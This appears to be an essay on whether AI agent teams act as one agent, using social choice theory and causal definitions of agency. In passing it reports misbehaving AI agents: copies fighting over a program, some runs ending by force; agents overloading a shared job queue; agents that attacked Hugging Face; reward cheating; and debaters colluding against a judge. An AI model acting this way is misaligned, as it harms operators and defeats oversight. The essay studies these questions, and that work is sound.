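# Shared base models and central orchestrators as confounds for apparent unity in AI agent teams

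## Agent teams and the possible sources of their unity

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads some text, picks an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and picks the next action. An agent team is several such agents working on a task together, whether or not they exchange messages. Companies use teams to write software, answer research questions and look for security flaws. People who watch a team often describe it as a single agent with a single goal.

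That description could be correct, but two common features of agent teams could also make it seem correct. The members often run the same model, and one of them often tells the rest what to do. Each is a confound, meaning another cause that would produce the same observation as the one an investigator is testing for. Anyone who wants to credit a goal to the team itself has to rule out both.

### How a team is built

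Every team starts from a base model, a trained language model defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An operator can run one base model many times at once. Each running instance is a copy with its own task and its own context, the text available to it at that moment. Copies of one model share all their weights but may share nothing else, and text that one copy reads reaches the others only if something passes it on. Two copies behave differently because of their prompts (the instructions they start with), the text they receive later, and chance in how a language model picks its words.

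In many designs, an orchestrator turns the copies into a team. An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to the others or has the final say on the team's output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a clear example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). When a user asks a question, a lead agent draws up a plan and saves it to a memory store in case its context overflows. The lead then creates sub-agents to do parts of the job, and gives each an objective, an output format and limits on its task. The sub-agents search in parallel and report back to the lead, which sends out more of them if it finds gaps and combines the results. In this version, the sub-agents could not coordinate with one another.

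*Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for a programming tool, describes a looser design. A lead agent creates teammates, which claim jobs from a shared task list, and each agent has a mailbox for direct messages. Teammates run the same model as the lead unless the user or a setting specifies another. Anthropic also allows the plan to be kept in a script, so an orchestrator doesn't have to be a language model.

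A team can also work without a central orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. The copies could communicate only through a shared code repository. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

### What people mean by "acting as one"

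People who call a team one agent usually point to some mix of four things: the members agree, the team's choices fit together over time as those of a person with settled preferences would, the members divide the work without duplicating it, and the team keeps pursuing a goal despite setbacks.

Carlini built the compiler team's division of labour and persistence into the surrounding program. A copy claimed a job by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two copies tried to claim the same job, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another. Carlini also assigned some specialist roles, such as documentation and removing duplicate code. A short script ran in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever one ended.

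Agreement can arise just as easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a project in which 30 agents on the same model started together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If 18 of 30 human programmers had chosen the same branch name, we would suspect that they had talked.

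### Four explanations

Such observations have at least four possible causal explanations. In the diagrams below, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y. M is a shared base model or prompt, O is an orchestrator, A1 to A3 are the team members, and G is a goal of the team.

```
Common cause          M → A1     M → A2     M → A3

Command               O → A1     O → A2     O → A3

Mutual influence      A1 ⇄ A2    A2 ⇄ A3    A3 ⇄ A1

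System-level agency   (A1 ⇄ A2 ⇄ A3) → G → (A1, A2, A3)
```

A common cause acts on each agent separately and makes them alike without any contact between them. Shared weights are the obvious example, but a shared prompt or the same bug in the same file can also do this. Agents can be alike without having a common goal. Anthropic had three copies of one model port the same program, each to a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The copies assumed that someone was obstructing them and fought over the program. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. So the base model affected how the conflict went, but the goals came from the prompts.

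When an orchestrator commands a team, the team pursues the orchestrator's goal or that of the user who instructed the orchestrator. An agent's job title is not enough to establish that it commands the others. That depends on what they do when its orders change. In Anthropic's game-building project, one version of the prompt named an agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, but the results differed little from those of a prompt that just told agents to form teams.

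Common cause and command are easy to confuse, probably because a diagram of either has one source with an arrow to each member. But an orchestrator acts during the task and can respond to events, while the shared model's weights were there before the task began.

Agents can influence each other without a central source. This influence can be measured as coupling, the degree to which one agent's output changes when another agent's output changes. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports strong coupling between agents that had not been told about each other. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a storage space that the prompt presented as a private convenience. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation, and neither half could be finished alone. The storage was actually shared, so the two agents with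 these tasks found each other's intermediate results. Both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. When the researchers made the storage private, this happened in none of the 50 runs in either implementation.

These agents depended on each other completely, but each was only trying to finish its own sum, so the result can be explained without a group goal. System-level agency is a stronger claim. It requires goal-directed behaviour by the team as a whole that doesn't just reflect one member's goal or a habit shared by every member. This is why its diagram includes a loop through G. G stands for an aim rather than an extra agent. The members' interaction sustains this aim, which in turn steers what they do.

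Mutual influence can produce a collective pattern that works against every member's goal. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, each agent polled the system at high frequency to get its own jobs through, which made things worse for the others. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

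A dispute about social conventions shows how hard it can be to tell even the simpler explanations apart. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a "naming game" in which randomly paired agents each pick a word, scoring points if the words match and losing points if they differ. Whole populations settled on one word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be replaying what they had learned about such games in training, which would be a common cause of their agreement. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it was, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the word as the best move after a match.

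*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that this knowledge cannot produce the population-wide result. Different pairs match on different words at first, so if every agent stuck to its first success, the population would stay divided. A small committed minority could also overturn an established word, which should not happen if each agent were following a script from training. The reply seems right on this point, because recognising the game explains why an agent repeats a winning word, but a minority can overturn that word only through contact with other agents. A later paper from the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), found that interaction can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual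 preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents.

None of this amounts to a group goal, and Flint Ashery and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population. By their definition, a convention may arise as an "unintended consequence" of local attempts to coordinate, so agents can influence one another without sharing an aim. The difference between mutual influence and a common aim also matters outside the laboratory. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* leaves open whether the OpenAI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face in 2026 made each other worse or together amounted to a badly aligned agent.

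### Ten copies and one orchestrator

Suppose that ten copies of one model answer the same question with no contact whatever, and that each picks option B with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten pick B is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that exactly nine do is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.39. So the team is unanimous in about 35% of trials, and at least nine of the ten agree in about 74%. (The copies could also unite on A, but the odds against that are ten billion to one.)

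The proper baseline for judging whether the copies' unanimity reflects coordination is ten copies that cannot communicate. Ten fair coins all land the same way in about 0.2% of trials, so an investigator who used coins as the baseline would find unanimity some 180 times more often than expected by chance, and might conclude that the copies had communicated.

The same habit can make the copies' answers correlate even when no copy has affected any other. Suppose the model picks B with probability 0.9 on half of a set of questions and A with probability 0.9 on the other half. Over the whole set, each copy picks B half the time, any two copies agree on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), and the correlation between their answers is 0.64.

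Now suppose an orchestrator directs the ten workers and always orders B. Each worker independently follows the order with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks A. On the original question, this team is also unanimous in 35% of trials and has at least nine workers in agreement in 74%. Its answers have exactly the same distribution as those of the unconnected copies, so no statistic computed from the answers can distinguish the two teams, however many trials one collects. Changing the orchestrator's order can distinguish them. If it orders A, its workers' answers shift to A, while the unconnected copies continue to favor B because they have no orchestrator.

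Some orchestrators would leave evidence in the voting record. If the orchestrator picks B in 90% of trials and the workers always obey, each worker still picks B with probability 0.9, but every trial is unanimous. The frequency of split votes can therefore help reveal an orchestrator, but only if one knows how reliably the workers obey, which outsiders seldom know.

### Which remedy works against which cause

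Stopping a team from doing harm requires knowing which diagram applies. Cutting communication works when the agents influence one another, as the drop to 0 of 50 in the shared-storage experiment shows, but it would not change the behavior of ten copies that had no contact in the first place.

Developers can address a common cause by retraining the model or by changing something else the copies share. Carlini met this problem when the compiler team reached the Linux kernel. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. More messages might have helped, but Carlini instead had an established compiler build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the team's compiler. This changed the copies' shared situation without changing their weights, so they ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

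Replacing or rewriting the orchestrator counteracts unity that comes from command. In its research system, Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the sub-agents behaved. The company called this "emergent" because nobody had programmed it. But the sub-agents could not coordinate with each other, and the change began with the lead, so the effect counts as command here.

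The remedies for the two confounds overlap. Cutting off all messages also cuts off the orchestrator's orders. Retraining the members' base model also retrains the orchestrator if it runs on the same model, which is the default in Claude Code teams. If the team's apparent goal then disappeared, either the shared model or the orchestrator could still have been its source. A replacement test tries to separate the two by changing the orchestrator or the members' base model, ideally one at a time, and checking whether the apparent goal remains.

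### Emergence by anecdote

Much of the literature on "emergent" behaviour in agent teams includes no test of this kind. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention such behaviour, meaning behaviour that the parts show only when they interact. Only a few of the papers defined a clear measure of it. Most judged it qualitatively and reported the most notable episodes, a practice that the position paper's slides criticise as "Emergence as Anecdote, Not Science". For example, one project let agents build societies in the video game Minecraft and, based on what the researchers observed, described milestones on the way to an AI civilisation.

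La Malfa and colleagues raise both confounds, though not under those names. They ask whether the reported behaviours are just what powerful general-purpose models do anyway, and they observe that in most agent tools the cooperation comes from an orchestrator, a fixed workflow or the prompts. They do not test either explanation on an actual team. Their survey establishes that most of these claims were made without the means to check them, though the reported effects may still be real. Since then, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) has applied statistical tests for emergence to groups of agents. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still teaches readers to question claims of emergence and collective intelligence.

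The position paper also acknowledges an objection to its demand for measures. Biologists recognised flocks of birds, and economists recognised market crashes, by looking, and the study of agent teams might reasonably begin the same way. This is fair for patterns that anyone can see, but an observer has to infer a goal from behaviour, and ten copies of a model with a shared habit can produce that behaviour without the goal. La Malfa and colleagues suggest a useful distinction. Agents told to maximise productivity may find a way to cheat the reward, which is surprising but still concerns the objective they were given. Alternatively, a new objective may appear that is not part of the system's design. Only the second case comes close to system-level agency, and even then one would have to show that the objective belonged to the team and not to the orchestrator or to every copy of the model.

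## What consistent group decisions do and do not prove

A person who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C as well. When a team's decisions are consistent in this way, an observer may conclude that the team has preferences of its own. This inference has some merit, because a group's votes can contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent. A group that keeps avoiding contradictions therefore needs an explanation. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual views into collective ones, offers several possible explanations, including both a shared base model and a central orchestrator.

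### Consistent members, inconsistent majorities

The Marquis de Condorcet described the best-known case in 1785. Three voters rank three options, and the group compares the options two at a time by majority vote.

| | Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | B, C, A | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | C, A, B | yes | no | no |
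| Majority | none | yes | yes | no |

The group prefers A to B and B to C, but also C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another. The group could vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining option, but then the order of voting determines the winner. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C.

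Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three agents review a change to a program and all agree that the team should approve it only if it fixes the bug (P) and breaks nothing else (Q).

| | Fixes the bug (P) | Breaks nothing (Q) | Approve (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority holds that the change fixes the bug, breaks nothing, and should be rejected. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract existed, most may find that the defendant broke it, and most may still find the defendant not liable.

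*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) showed that the two problems have the same structure. With an odd number of voters, majority voting can produce a contradiction only if some rule links three or more yes-or-no questions and cannot be broken down into rules about two. If a rule forbids one combination of answers to two questions, the group can break it only if a majority gives the first answer and a majority gives the second. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that member would have broken the rule alone. So any team whose members are each consistent would pass a test of consistency on pairs of questions.

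### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one procedure, and one might hope for a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every alternative has a serious cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: it can handle any combination of individual rankings.
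- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every member ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how the members rank X against Y.
- No dictator: there is no member whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.

If there are at least three options, no procedure meets all five.

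The proof works by shrinking the set of members who can force a result. Call a set of members decisive if the group ranks X above Y whenever all of them do, for every X and Y and whatever the others think. Unanimity makes the whole group decisive. Take any decisive set of two or more members, split it into two parts, and give everyone the rankings from Condorcet's example:

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
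| Part 1 of the decisive set | A, B, C |
| Part 2 of the decisive set | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

Both parts rank B above C, so the group must too. If the group ranks A above C, part 1 has prevailed alone, because everyone else ranks C above A. If it doesn't, the group ranks C at least as high as A, and since it ranks B above C, it must rank B above A. Only part 2 ranks B above A, so part 2 has prevailed alone.

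A set of members that prevails alone on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose the set gets X above Y against everyone else's opposition. Suppose also that its members rank X above Y and Y above Z, while all the others rank Y above both X and Z. The group ranks X above Y because the set prevails, and Y above Z because everyone does, so it must rank X above Z. The others could rank X and Z either way, and by independence the rest of their rankings can't affect how the group ranks that pair. So the set gets X above Z whatever the others think, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs. One can then split this smaller set again, and keep going until it has a single member, who is a dictator.

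### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved a similar result for beliefs. It applies to a group of at least two members who consider at least the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and "not both P and Q". Each member takes a view on every proposition, never contradicts themselves, and accepts whatever their views imply.

List and Pettit showed that no procedure for combining members' views can both meet three conditions and always give the group views as complete and consistent as its members'. Universal domain means that the procedure can handle any combination of complete and consistent individual views. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which member holds which views. Systematicity means that the procedure applies the same rule to every proposition, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

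The code review example contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters. P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters (Agents 1 and 2 for "not both"), so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" because it has rejected "not both". But "P and Q" implies P, which it has also rejected.

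Larger teams have the same problem. An odd-sized team can consist of the original three agents plus pairs in which one agent accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, to Q and to "not both", so all three keep their majorities. In an even-sized team, the members can split evenly on "P and Q", and then the group must accept both that claim and its negation, or neither.

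In a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, List and Pettit explain that neither theorem follows trivially from the other. The theorems have much the same use for agent teams, since each lists conditions and a consistent group must violate at least one of them.

### Copies and orchestrators

List and Pettit go through the ways in which real groups escape the theorem, and two of these correspond closely to the confounds. A group whose members' views converge no longer has to cope with every combination of views, so it can do without universal domain. A group that lets one member decide gives up anonymity. Here is the code review again, with each agent's views on P, Q and approval:

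| Team | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Team's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing agents, majority vote | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no |
| Three copies, majority vote | yes, no, no | yes, no, no | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Differing agents, Agent 1 decides | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no |

The copies and the orchestrated team announce the same perfectly consistent views. Neither group had to do anything to make them consistent, because the copies share one consistent set of views and the orchestrated team just repeats Agent 1's.

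Copies that sometimes disagree can still make consistent group decisions. In a team of three, two members with the same ranking are enough to rule out a cycle. Suppose each copy ranks three options in the order A, B, C with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other five rankings at random. Three such copies, voting without contact, produce a cycle in about 0.2% of votes.

Disagreement among the members is not enough to make consistency informative either. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that an odd-sized group voting by majority stays consistent if its members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. For example, three copies of a model might be prompted to act as a strict, a moderate and a lenient reviewer. The strict one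 rejects both P and Q, the moderate one accepts only P, and the lenient one accepts both. They disagree on every question, but the majority always sides with the moderate reviewer, so the group is consistent whenever that reviewer is.

However, an agent that is always on the winning side may not be in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee member called Zelig, who adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. On a committee of three, Zelig and that neighbour form a majority, so Zelig always wins and counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, despite being a follower. An agent that copies its neighbour would leave the same voting record as an orchestrator. Again, the only way to tell the two apart is to change the agent's views.

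The way most agent teams decide adds to the problem. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most systems use a majority vote, a judge or consensus. A judge with the final say is an orchestrator. Consensus can avoid contradictions by leaving questions open. List and Pettit give a threshold for this. With k linked questions, a group avoids inconsistency if it accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the three questions in the code review, that is more than two thirds, so a team of three would need unanimity and the differing agents would settle none of the questions.

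That leaves majority voting, but a team that votes once for a single answer cannot contradict itself. Teams that rank their options provide better data. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) includes a ranked-voting protocol, in which every agent ranks all the final answers. An investigator could check these ballots for cycles in the majority's preferences.

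So consistency is informative only if the members differ, in more than one dimension, and nobody dictates. (Whether a group with a dictator counts as an agent at all is a separate question, and depends on the definition.)

### How many votes a test needs

Even when these conditions hold, one consistent result means little. Three voters can each rank three options in six ways, which gives 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if each voter holds a different one of the three rankings in Condorcet's table, or of the three that run in the opposite direction. Each set can be divided among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. A team with random rankings would therefore pass the test 94.4% of the time. An investigator would need to test 53 unrelated sets of three options to bring the chance of such a team passing on all of them below 5%.

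More options help, because with four, the chance that no option beats all the others doubles to one in nine. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) cites results by May and Sauermann for a fixed number of voters and a growing number of options. For three voters, the chance that some option beats all the others shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options, so a hundred times as many options make such a winner about ten times rarer. In *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved that this chance also falls with every extra option in very large groups.

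When beliefs are linked, how they are linked matters more than the number of questions. If three agents answer P and Q at random, six of the 64 possible combinations of views (9.4%) produce the contradiction in the code review. Adding a third requirement for approval lowers the figure to 42 out of 512 (8.2%), because every requirement now needs a majority. It is better to ask whether P and Q have the same answer. The majority then contradicts itself whenever each agent holds a different combination of views on P and Q, which happens in 24 of the 64 cases (37.5%). Seven unrelated sets of these questions would bring the chance of random answers passing every set below 5%, compared with 31 sets of the original kind.

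All these figures assume random and independent views, which no real team has. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that the chance of a winner can be anywhere between a fixed minimum and 1, depending on how the voters' preferences are distributed. An investigator who can see the ballots doesn't need to estimate this chance and can look only at what the team did in cases where a majority vote would have produced a contradiction. It would be even better to give the agents different evidence, so that they disagree in the required pattern every time.

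### Accepting what most members reject

List and Pettit describe another way to reach consistent decisions, and this one does look like something a group does for itself. The group can give up systematicity by treating some questions as more basic than others. Under a premise-based procedure, the three reviewers vote only on P and Q, and the team derives its decision from the results. The differing agents would then approve the change, even though two of the three would have rejected it.

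List and Pettit also give a more extreme example. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device that guards against electrocution. They agree that they should make this sacrifice if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker accepts two of these premises and rejects a different one. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but every premise has a two-to-one majority, so a premise-based procedure commits the group to making it.

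A group decision that every worker rejects is a positive sign of a view that belongs to the group. It can't be a habit that all the workers share, and no single worker can have dictated it. Identical copies could never produce this sign, because if all the members hold the same consistent views, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion must give the same result.

Copies whose answers vary can produce it, though. If each copy accepts each premise of the code review with probability 0.7, independently of everything else, three copies will show the same pattern as the differing agents in 13% of trials, more often than if they had answered at random. These copies have the same tendencies, so their disagreement is only noise.

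An orchestrator can also produce this sign on its own. If Agent 3 has the final say in the code review, it will announce "yes, yes, approve" because that is its own opinion, which exactly matches the premise-based result. In the safety example, no worker could do this, but a non-voting manager who believes all three premises could. Changing the votes distinguishes the two cases. If Agent 1 switches to "no" on P, a premise-based team reverses its decision, while Agent 3 still approves. If the agents' views vary at random, a given agent matches the majority on both premises with probability 9/16, so its chance of matching ten times in a row is about 0.3%.

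A more careful orchestrator could count the votes on the premises accurately and announce whatever conclusion follows. It would pass this test, but a short script could do the same. The team's decision would depend on its members' votes, the orchestrator would add no goal of its own, and the consistency would come from the person who chose the rule.

I worry most about fake unity produced by an orchestrator that chooses the decision procedure after seeing the agents' views.

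The orchestrator asks the agents about P and Q when it wants the change approved, and asks them directly whether to approve when it wants the change turned down. With the differing agents, it gets its way both times without altering a vote, and each decision looks reasonable on its own. List and Pettit concede that no particular propositions are the natural premises, and that people often disagree about which ones to start from. An investigator would therefore need to find out who chose the premises, and whether they did so before seeing the votes.

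If a premise-based team approves a harmful change that every agent would have rejected, it is also hard to hold any one of them responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, cite a proof by Braham and van Hees that, in settings of this kind, only a dictatorship can always avoid both this gap and what Braham and van Hees call "fragmentation" of responsibility. Designers who want clear accountability thus have a reason to install an orchestrator, which brings the confound back.

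### Consistency inherited from the base model

A team of copies also starts with whatever consistency its base model has. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

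Copies of one base model could show orderly preferences over hundreds of outcomes without communicating. A team's consistency should therefore be compared with that of one copy working alone. Mixing base models may make little difference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, even across model families, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason.

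Later work casts doubt on whether consistent choices reveal a goal even in a single model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a preference ranking to each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons. So the models could do better work, but they didn't do it for the outcomes they claimed to prefer. A team of copies could inherit these consistent preferences without having any corresponding goal.

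Other researchers dispute the consistency itself. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce models' average numerical judgments, and concludes that it cannot. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people in moral dilemmas. They found preference cycles that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

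Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains a "parliament of thoughts", several rankings that are each consistent but form a cycle when combined, as in Condorcet's paradox. On the moral dilemmas, they estimated that the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They have no independent evidence that these rankings exist inside the models, and they say only that the models choose as if they did.

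These findings are compatible with a low overall rate of cycles, since one ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still fail systematically on some. But if Chawla and colleagues are right, three copies of one model could vote by three different rankings and produce a genuine cycle. Cycles would therefore not prove that a team's members run on different base models, just as their absence does not prove that the team has preferences of its own.

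## What definitions of an agent say about copies and orchestrators

If consistent choices don't establish that a team has a goal, how the team would behave in different circumstances might. Several definitions of an agent build on that idea, and they treat copies and orchestrators quite differently. Some people reject the usual framing of this question because they think a shared model or a single controller is exactly what makes a team one agent.

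### Adapting for a reason

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent if it is useful to treat it as one, whatever goes on inside it. An observer who takes this "intentional stance" supposes that the system has beliefs and desires, works out what it would sensibly do, and checks whether it does that. This standard is rather easy to meet. By supposing that a team wants B, an observer can predict the behavior of ten copies with a habit of picking B, or of a team whose orchestrator wants B.

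A test based only on a system's actual behavior can also count accidentally useful objects as agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

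Their worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Ice on the floor sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

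The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that the position was only a means of getting the cheese.

The mouse has to know about the change, which excludes some familiar devices. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good actions). The finished policy no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

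This is awkward for language models, whose weights normally stay fixed while they work. A copy can still read that its situation has changed and act differently. Whether that counts as a new policy or as a fixed policy with a new input depends on how the investigator sets up the model. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since the variables an investigator includes affect which ones come out as decisions or goals. For agent teams, a workable choice is to treat the task briefing as setting the policy and later messages as inputs.

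Their procedure then groups decisions into agents by the outcomes the decisions serve, which causes errors with teams. In one of their examples, a robot helps a human whose preferences it must infer from the human's actions. The robot's and the human's decisions serve the same outcome, so the procedure wrongly assigns them all to a single agent. It would make the same mistake with ten copies of a model that were each told to make the same program pass its tests, even if the copies had no contact. If each copy had its own program, the procedure would count ten agents.

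### When members add up to one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build on this definition to ask when several agents can count as one. They start from a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs in which arrows show what affects what. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, which can respond to other mechanisms, as the mouse's policy responds to the ice.

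In this framework, an agent is a decision whose policy is the rational one for some utility function in every possible context. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome, and "rational" usually means a best response, the policy with the highest expected utility given all the other mechanisms. This definition includes everything, even a rock, because its behavior is a best response to a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must respond differently to the same observations in at least two contexts.

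To move from members to group, the investigator draws a second, simpler model in which the group makes a single decision. One translation, τ, turns the members' actions and outcomes into the group's. Another, ω, turns changes to the members' mechanisms into changes to the group's. The simple model is a valid abstraction if two routes always give the same result:

```
Route 1   change the members' model → solve it → translate the result with τ
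Route 2   translate the change with ω → change the group's model → solve it
```

In a strong abstraction, every possible change to the group's model corresponds to some change to the members' model. If the abstraction is strong and the group's single decision satisfies the definition of an agent, the members form a collective agent. They don't need shared plans or even knowledge of each other.

The best example is a standard design in reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The actor's utility is the critic's rating and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its own predictions, so neither is maximising reward.

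Suppose the reward comes with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.9. The critic computes that action 0 earns a reward with probability 0.38 and action 1 with probability 0.74, so the actor picks action 1. If the two states' reward probabilities are swapped, the critic's figures become 0.62 and 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0. The pair changes its behaviour exactly as a single reward-seeking agent would, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities.

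The actor always obeys the critic, but that doesn't explain why the pair pursues reward, because the critic's own goal is accuracy. The pursuit of reward appears only when both parts are in place, which makes this a real, if tiny, example of a goal that belongs to a system and to neither of its parts. Analyzing the critic alone would also miss a safety problem, because it would suggest that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world, when the pair plainly does. Engineers deliberately built actor-critic systems to seek reward, so this behavior is not surprising.

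Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Their Proposition 16 states that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if the group's model is a strong abstraction of the members' model, each member's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and τ preserves every distinction in what the group observes.

The proof compares any two contexts the group could face. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to some change in the members' surroundings. The members' policies are the same after either change, so the members, and therefore the group, respond to any given observation in the same way. A non-trivial agent must respond differently in at least two contexts, so this group does not qualify.

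The condition on τ prevents a group from appearing to change its policy when none of its members has. For example, guards might always stop traffic on a red light and always let it through on an orange one, while a group model treats both colours as "warm". If red lights became more common, the group would appear to stop traffic on warm lights more often, although no guard had changed policy.

Proposition 16 gives the right result for the simplest team of copies. Ten copies with fixed weights, fixed prompts and no contact have constant policies, which respond to nothing, so the group is not a non-trivial agent however often its members agree. Few working teams are this unresponsive. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results of this kind to check AI debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and which fails if the debaters collude. But if a debater would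 change strategy on learning that the judge scores differently, its policy is not constant, and the proposition can't rule out that the pair is a group agent. This doesn't show that the pair is one, since the proposition gives only sufficient conditions for ruling out a group agent.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

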